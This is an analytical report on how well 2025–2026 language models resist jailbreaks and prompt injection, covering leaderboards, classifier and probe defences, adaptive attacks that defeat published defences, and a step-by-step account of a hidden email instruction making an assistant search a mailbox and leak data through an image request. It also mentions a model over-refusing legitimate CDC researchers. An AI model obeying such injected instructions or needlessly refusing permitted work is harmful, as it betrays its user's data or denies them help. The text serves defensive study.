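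AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Greater capability can even make a model easier to jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues foresaw, if it understands a language or an encoding that its monitor does not.

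The competition involved attacks on agents, so the correlation might differ for ordinary chatbots. But it would have to be much stronger before anyone could rely on general progress to solve the problem.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard tries to quantify each model's resistance to jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code and online forums, which a program could combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 based on a sense of what tends to succeed.

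The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack. Each area had 72 requests, half technical and half openly malicious. Outside specialists reviewed the technical ones to check that the information itself was dangerous and that a user could not simply reword the request as an innocent question. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of them in the areas where the specialists had disagreed most.

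An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. The main comparison covered what were then the newest models from four companies, tested in late June and mid-July 2026.

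| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and under 2%. Someone with that experience could expect to succeed within two or three tries, so the prices are closer to what a patient beginner would pay. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more areas at once. They did best where random search had already done well, which suggests that experience helped the expert exploit the same weaknesses more efficiently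 rather than find new ones.

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what one would sell for. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price for Grok's weakest area, cyberattack. The overall price is higher because the researchers counted a jailbreak that works in several areas only once. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as one that worked in every area. In the full report, however, the price is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and none of the expert's 500 attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

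That last result was an improvement on the previous version, Grok 4.3, for which ten of the expert's attacks had been universal for biology. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. The pattern resembles AISI's finding that developers protect biology first.

The judge's errors may partly explain some of the zeros. It missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other area. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have been quite that even, since some attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold, but the report's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

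Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, which is strong but limited evidence of their resistance to jailbreaks. When 1,000 random draws produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a space of 100 million attacks, that would allow about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make that many less plausible, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack, so luck is not a convincing explanation.

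The larger limitation is that all the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses, because running them against so many requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of pre-launch testing, and OpenAI fixed the ones it received.

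This is consistent with FAR.AI's result of zero. FAR.AI tested the released product, after those repairs, with ready-made attacks, while AISI's specialists worked on earlier versions and could build an attack for the system they faced. FAR.AI's result is the better guide to whether GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the jailbreaks in general circulation, and AISI's to what a skilled and persistent team could do.

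### Results from longer conversations

Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker kept pressing. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single messages and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time in conversations.

Attacks succeeded much more often in conversations than in single messages, even against models that had looked nearly immune. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast. Three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations, so persistence does not always help the attacker. But the two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so single-message tests are a poor substitute for tests with conversations.

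Conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Developers who build on the model choose this setting, and their users may never know which one they chose. Timm and colleagues ran the models at high reasoning levels wherever they found universal jailbreaks, so Grok and Gemini could well be more vulnerable at lower reasoning levels than the leaderboard shows.

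The general press covered Cisco's work in July. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The highest success rate in the article is 88%, the same as in Cisco's own results, so it may describe the same tests.

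Cisco found that no model was fully resistant, while FAR.AI's leaderboard, published the same week, listed two models with zero universal jailbreaks. Most of the difference comes from the definition of success. FAR.AI counts only jailbreaks that work on more than 75% of requests. A jailbreak that works on half of them gives a success rate of 50% in an ordinary test but adds nothing to FAR.AI's count, so a model could fail fairly often without having a single universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's attacks also followed a fixed script, even when they included a second message, while Cisco's made repeated attempts over several turns. Finally, Cisco's published figures are for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which are older than the versions FAR.AI tested.

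The companies' ranking varies less between tests than their scores do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did much better than Google's and xAI's in FAR.AI's tests, and the large increases for Gemini and Grok in Cisco's tests fit the same pattern. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security in its own index. The ranking is probably more useful than any single percentage to someone choosing a model.

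None of these rankings accounts for excessive refusals, so a chatbot that refused every request would come first in all of them. The same article by Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people catch mainly from rodents. A developer can lower a model's attack success rate by making it refuse legitimate users like these, so a low rate is more informative when the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests.

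### System cards and the newest models

The July tests predate the current flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Much of the evidence on recent releases comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Developers know their own models best, but they also choose the tests and decide which failures count as serious.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this did not count as a real jailbreak. Another technique prompted US export controls. When Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 returned on 1 July, Fable had a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

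A 99% block rate is less secure than it sounds if an attacker can retry freely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an almost 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying would help much less if the classifier consistently stops the same requests, and the block rate alone doesn't show which case applies. The figure also covers only one known technique. FAR.AI's broader tests of Fable 5 took place about two weeks later, so the model's clean result applies to the version with the new protection.

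In its September system card, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less serious ones. In ordinary safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. When Anthropic tested the model in its own chat application, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results, so another company's product that uses the model without those instructions might do worse.

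The system card for GPT-5.6 reports that OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older type of graphics processor, or about 80 years on a single chip. Even at an assumed price of one dollar an hour, the search would have cost 50 times as much as FAR.AI's lower bound for an attacker. OpenAI's effort helps to explain why FAR.AI's cheap search found nothing, though AISI's experts still succeeded before the launch.

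OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It based this on its own tests and on a programme of internal and outside attacks. System cards commonly make such comparisons, which FAR.AI rightly criticised in its announcement. They can show that a model has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's model or whether it is secure enough.

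The improvement may not last. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on their system card, notes that OpenAI saw both models' resistance to jailbreaks decline and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks this reversed part of the decline.

A newer version of a model can refuse fewer dangerous requests than an older one. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the separate biology classifiers, leaving only the model's own training as a safeguard. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, this variant rarely refused. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested in the same condition, had refused such requests.

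SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them all from the start, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the flaw. If the flaw had reached the released product, customers would probably have seen no difference, but the classifiers would have been the only working barrier, and anyone who got past them would have met little further resistance.

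Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak result for one therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

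## Filters and other safeguards against jailbreaks

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers switched off showed that one layer of protection can hide a weakness in another. Developers use several layers because each relies on different information and fails in different ways. Safety training changes how the model itself responds, and classifiers check its inputs and outputs. Other safeguards check the model's internal activity, an account's history or the customer's identity.

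### Safety training that reasons about policy

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to recall the safety policy at this stage and consider whether it covers the request. This should help with the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues found, because the decision to refuse no longer depends on the first words of the answer.

A model's own reasoning can act as a safeguard that covers the whole conversation and needs no separate system, but the extra tokens make each answer slower and more expensive. Timm and colleagues report that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to detect a deceptive request. A separate monitor can also read the reasoning and intervene before the answer appears. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences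 against misuse. The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* links Gleave's change of mind partly to reasoning models.

Reasoning alone does not stop all jailbreaks, though. In FAR.AI's tests, cheap universal jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even at their highest reasoning level. The same model processes the attacker's text and does the reasoning, so a convincing false premise can mislead its reasoning too.

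### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier does not have to be helpful, so a harmless-looking instruction to cooperate is less effective against it. The best-documented example is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its filters are trained using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

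Anthropic used the rules in the constitution to generate training examples. A model without safety training wrote questions covering every category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks and added a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers would learn not to block harmless requests. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and run the process again.

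The system has two classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model generates it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Because this filter doesn't need the complete answer before it can act, users can still see the answer appear word by word.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

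None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers demanded as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. Many of the better reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to match many items on the checklist.

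The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it. The trial showed that classifiers can hold off skilled attackers when the developer gives little weight to usefulness, but a deployed model must also be useful, which makes the problem much harder.

Sharma and colleagues compared the layers on a sample of the testers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed their questions so much to get past the filters. Safety training did very little against these determined testers, reducing the figure only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

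The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and more rules about what to allow. They tested it on requests about chemical weapons, using types of attack that they had left out of the training examples. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against safety training alone and less than 5% of the time against the new system. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. The extra refusals were more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry, so they affected students and chemists more than other users. The bounty hunters did not get to attack this version, so it may be less secure than these results suggest.

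Blocking some answers can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success if the attacker needs many. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps, each requiring information from the chatbot. In a simple version of their model, an attacker who gets a detailed answer 60% of the time has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all the details for a ten-step project. The researchers offer this only as an illustration. A real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere, and the steps may not be equally hard.

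### What the 2026 version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, which the input classifier let through. Others got the model to answer in disguised language that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. These disguises also impaired the model. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it only to 49%. This difference is concerning because an attacker might find a disguise that impairs the model even less.

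The fix was a classifier, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, that reads each part of the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the old pair but took 50% more computing, so the researchers put a smaller classifier that needs less computing in front of it. The smaller classifier checks everything and passes on anything suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they lead only to a second check, not to a refusal. In the final version, the first check is made by a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs even less computing.

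Testers attacked each version with questions about the same kinds of weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if one attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk flaws found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
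| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fortyfold reduction in computing given in the paper's summary is relative to the computing-heavy exchange classifier. Relative to the old system, the reduction is still about 28-fold. The researchers also compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but they measured 0.073% for the old type of system themselves, so the improvement for users may be fairly small.

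The gain in security is also less certain than it looks in the table. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the two-stage version's rate, that many attempts would have turned up between one and two, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. At the old system's rate, they would have turned up three or four. The stronger evidence of a gain is that nobody in the final trial got reasonably detailed answers to all eight questions, while four jailbreaks did against the old system.

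### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the total over a short run of tokens so one odd word doesn't block a whole answer.

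A probe takes very little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. For one open model used as an illustration, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts, a probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. However, the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also works only on the model it was trained for, so developers have to train a new probe for each model.

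This approach also works in other kinds of model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produce different patterns in several open models. When a prompt resembled a jailbreak, their software skipped the layers where the pattern was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts on a version of Llama 3.1 without its safety training, and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. Disturbing the other 6% would be unacceptable in a commercial chatbot, but the experiment shows that some of the pattern remains even in a model that no longer refuses.

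### How much a flag proves

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 chats, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Harmful chats flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

Harmless chats flagged: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Share of flagged chats that are harmful: 95 / 1,095 ≈ 8.7%

The filter flags about 1,095 chats, and more than nine in ten of them are harmless. Although the filter is accurate, harmless chats are so common that even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes. Filters with higher error rates do far worse. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) describes a layered filter that detected 83% of attacks on average, with a 5% false positive rate. In the same million chats, it would catch 83 harmful ones and flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 600 flagged chats would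 be harmful.

Anthropic's final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 chats in a million. If 100 of those million chats were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. Nobody outside the company knows how many chats are harmful, and the number probably varies widely by subject.

When a filter mistakenly flags a harmless request, blocking the answer is a minor inconvenience, but the flag would be a poor reason to close the user's account or call the police.

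### Account monitoring and vetted users

Providers can reduce this uncertainty by looking at an account over time. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts are harmful and that the filter above checks two chats from each account. If the filter's mistakes were random, it would flag both chats for about 90 of the harmful accounts and for only one of the harmless ones. But the mistakes are not random, since a toxicologist who sets off the filter on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. Repeated flags therefore still need a human reviewer who can tell research from an attack.

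Account monitoring can also reveal a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking conversations, or a long series of failed jailbreaks. Searching for a way past a strong filter is easy to notice because it can take many attempts. Anthropic's bounty hunters made about 198,000 attempts to find one serious flaw in the final version of the company's filter, and unlike real attackers, they did not risk losing their accounts.

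A ban does little to stop someone who opens a new account or already has a working jailbreak. The attacker can also switch to a competitor's model, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the whole industry's safety depends heavily on its weakest models. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, since the provider has to keep and examine their conversations. It can discourage good-faith testing too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, so researchers may not feel safe reporting what they find.

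A provider can relax the filters for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. The base-rate calculation supports this policy. If harmful requests are much rarer among hospital researchers than among the public, nearly every flag on a researcher's work will be a mistake. But vetting takes time and tends to favour established institutions over independent researchers. It also does not stop an approved employee who turns malicious, or someone who steals an approved employee's password.

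### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Researchers often test a new defence by running a published collection of old attacks against it. The defence may do well because its designers had those attacks in mind or used them as training examples. A real attacker studies the defence and adapts after each failure.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The reported rate for MetaSecAlign, for example, was 2%. Using a standard set of fixed attacks, the researchers themselves measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. They then used automated programs that revised their attacks after each failure.

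| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Over 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

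The Circuit Breakers defence had stopped nearly all single-message attacks but not Crescendo. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on each task.

Some filters may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks; the other ten tests involved prompt injection. Three of the four filters were small models, much weaker than Anthropic's classifiers. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated search could use each filter's confidence scores, which users of a commercial chatbot would not see. The researchers accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

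But stronger classifiers are not immune either. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

No test can prove that a defence will stop every attack, so an evaluation is most convincing when capable people know how the defence works, have good reasons to break it and fail. Anthropic's bounty trials meet this standard better than most, since the company described the system to the testers in the first trial and paid for partial successes.

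### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard that found such large differences between companies, FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for all of them. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak that uses the leaderboard's techniques, alone or in combination, should reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues argue that companies can meet the standard with defences that others have already described publicly and use in their products. They recommend filters on inputs and outputs, monitors for the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training that gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's.

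FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum. A model that fails lacks protection its competitors have, but passing does not show that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

The most serious objection, which follows from the work of Nasr and colleagues, is that the standard covers only attacks fixed in advance. A developer could train against the listed techniques and pass without making its model much harder to attack. FAR.AI has reduced this risk by combining the techniques at random and keeping some attacks private. It also plans to update the standard. Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so these updates will probably have to be frequent. I still expect a fixed list to become less informative once companies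 start to optimise for it.

Another objection is that the standard covers only a few catastrophic kinds of misuse and omits fraud, harassment and self-harm. It also sets no limit on refusals of harmless requests, so a developer could pass with a model that refuses legitimate chemistry questions. Words such as "reasonable" and "reliably" are open to interpretation, although the leaderboard's 75% threshold quantifies one of them. Finally, FAR.AI is not fully independent of the industry, because it also tests models for AI companies before release.

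These seem to me like reasons to add requirements to a minimum standard rather than drop it. A model that fails against a fixed list of public techniques is unlikely to withstand an attacker who adapts.

### Open-weight models

FAR.AI tested only models that run on their developers' servers. Input filters, output filters, account bans and customer checks all depend on the developer hosting the model, because they are programs and procedures separate from the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. People who run such a model on their own computer can leave out the filters, and they have no account for the developer to close.

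A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can protect that service with all of these layers, but they have no effect on an attacker who downloads the same model. Even probes, which read the model's internal activations, don't help, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

Safety training is the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded open-weight model, and users can remove it. Kadali and Papalexakis used an "abliterated" Llama model, in which someone had disabled the safety training but kept the ability to follow instructions. A developer can fix a hosted model's weak filter after release, but an open-weight model has to be safe enough at release, even without its safeguards.

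### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Even on hosted models, filters may not keep up as the models become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

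*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This delay is separate from the pause on general release, which has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic decides that its classifiers meet the condition for release.

Anthropic has published some of the strongest results for any jailbreak filter, so its judgement that its classifiers need more work is worth taking seriously. More capable models also need stronger filters. A filter that takes an expert 30 hours to get past may be good enough for a model that could give a beginner only modest help with a weapon, but far too weak for one that could guide them through the whole project.

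## Why models follow instructions hidden in documents and web pages

Most jailbreak filters screen for forbidden requests, but a prompt injection doesn't have to contain one. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an assistant, but it becomes an attack when the instruction comes from a stranger. A defence therefore has to consider an instruction's source as well as its content.

A model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the documents and web pages it reads, because everything arrives as one sequence of tokens. Labels and training make it more likely to follow the right instructions but don't guarantee it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. Making a model ignore all instructions would therefore prevent injection but also make the model useless.

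### One email, from inbox to summary

Suppose a fraudster emails the tenant with the connected mailbox. Most of the message is an ordinary advertisement, but it also contains an instruction to the assistant in text the tenant cannot see. At first nothing happens. The email contains no program for antivirus software to find.

The next morning the tenant asks for a summary of the new mail, and the assistant's software copies the messages into the context window. The tenant's request is harmless, so a filter that checks only the user's words would find nothing to block.

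If the model treats the fraudster's instruction as part of the material, it writes a summary, which might mention that one advertisement contains something odd, but if it treats the instruction as a command, it writes a request to use a tool. In an early example from Microsoft, the assistant searches the mailbox for messages about sensitive subjects such as password resets. The software carries out the search because the request is in the right format and the assistant has the tenant's permission to read mail.

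The search results join the same sequence, which now holds both the private messages and the fraudster's instruction. In Microsoft's example, the assistant gets the data out by fetching an image from a server the attacker controls. It can then write the summary the tenant asked for, which mentions a parcel and a dentist's appointment and gives the tenant no reason to suspect anything.

The attack succeeded when the model began writing a tool request instead of a summary. After that, every part of the software worked as its developer intended, so an ordinary search for bugs might find nothing to fix.

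### The first demonstrations in working products

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first showed this danger in working applications. Most people had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. The researchers mainly targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search chatbot, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in invisible parts of pages on their own computers, so that the public wouldn't encounter them, and then chatted with Bing as a normal user would.

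In one test, the hidden text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and eventually asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Later it urged them to follow a link. The hidden text had set only the goal, and the model generated the conversation itself. In most of the tests, the injection continued to affect the model for the rest of the session.

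Bing Chat also ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but similar text worked when it arrived through a web page, apparently because the product checked only users' messages.

Greshake and colleagues built their own assistants to test abilities that were just reaching the market. One assistant read an email containing a malicious instruction, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the instruction to them, where other assistants might read it. Another saved part of an injection in its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation, when the saved note took effect again.

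The paper showed that the attacks could work but gives no success rates. The researchers' own assistants handled only prepared content, with the models' randomness turned off. The attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less convincing. Instructions in an imported package affected its suggestions in small examples but lost much of their effect in larger programs. Still, the paper's explanation that adding retrieved text to a prompt blurs the line between data and instructions applies to every assistant that reads outside material.

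### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, has a similar cause. It works when a website inserts what a user types, such as a name, directly into a database command.

Programmers have a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder, and sends the customer's text separately to fill it. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

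David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because LLMs have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can try to detect injections, mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these methods add a separation that the underlying technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing them.

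The comparison is right about the cause and the damage, since both attacks let a stranger use the application's authority by supplying text. It also gives a reason to distrust lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The comparison with database injection does not extend to the remedy, and the lack of separate channels for instructions and data in models is only part of the reason. A database only has to store or compare a customer's name, but an assistant has to interpret a letter from a tenant's landlord to be of any use. The letter may properly contain instructions, such as to reply by Friday or to pay the rent into a new account. Even a perfect label identifying the landlord as the source would not settle whether the tenant wants the assistant to act on those instructions. Some of the difficulty would probably remain even in a model with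 separate channels.

However, David C's argument is about what happens inside the model. The software around the model can still enforce firm limits on what it may do, and the same article recommends designing systems that way. Even a dependable fix doesn't guarantee safety, because people may not use it. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C the attacks peaked only around 2010, after most websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. The worry is that companies are now adding LLMs to their products without protecting them either.

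### Willison's three conditions for data theft

An injection can steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have stopped the fraudster's email from getting private data sent to the fraudster's server.

| What the developer removes | Why the theft fails | What an injection could still do |
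|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The assistant has nothing secret to send | Give the user false information |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The attacker's instruction never reaches the model | Nothing, since there is no injection |
| A way to send data out | The assistant may collect the data, but the attacker never receives it | Mislead the user, or change and delete files if the assistant has tools for that |

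The rule is hard to follow. A mailbox alone meets two of the three conditions, because it holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. It is also easy to overlook ways for data to leave, such as loading an image, calling another company's service or showing a link that the user might click. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-sharing site, that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

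Willison lists more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the stolen data left. This stopped the theft, but an attacker could presumably still make the model follow the hidden instruction. Such fixes also don't protect people who combine tools from different suppliers themselves, since no single vendor controls the whole setup.

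Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of injections. Willison regards 95% as a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

The three conditions apply only to theft. An assistant with no way to send anything out could still delete the tenant's files or hide the landlord's deadline.

### Training models to rank instructions

Models have no built-in way to separate instructions from other text, so developers try to teach them the difference. They rank the sources of text, often calling the ranking an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt usually comes first, then the user's messages, then web pages, emails and tool results. In training, the model sees examples in which low-ranking text contains a conflicting instruction, and it is rewarded for continuing the user's task. It also needs examples in which it should follow a document,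 or it would learn to refuse when a user asks it to follow a recipe.

This training gives the model a tendency that can be strong, but an attacker may still overcome it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a defence that used this general kind of training.

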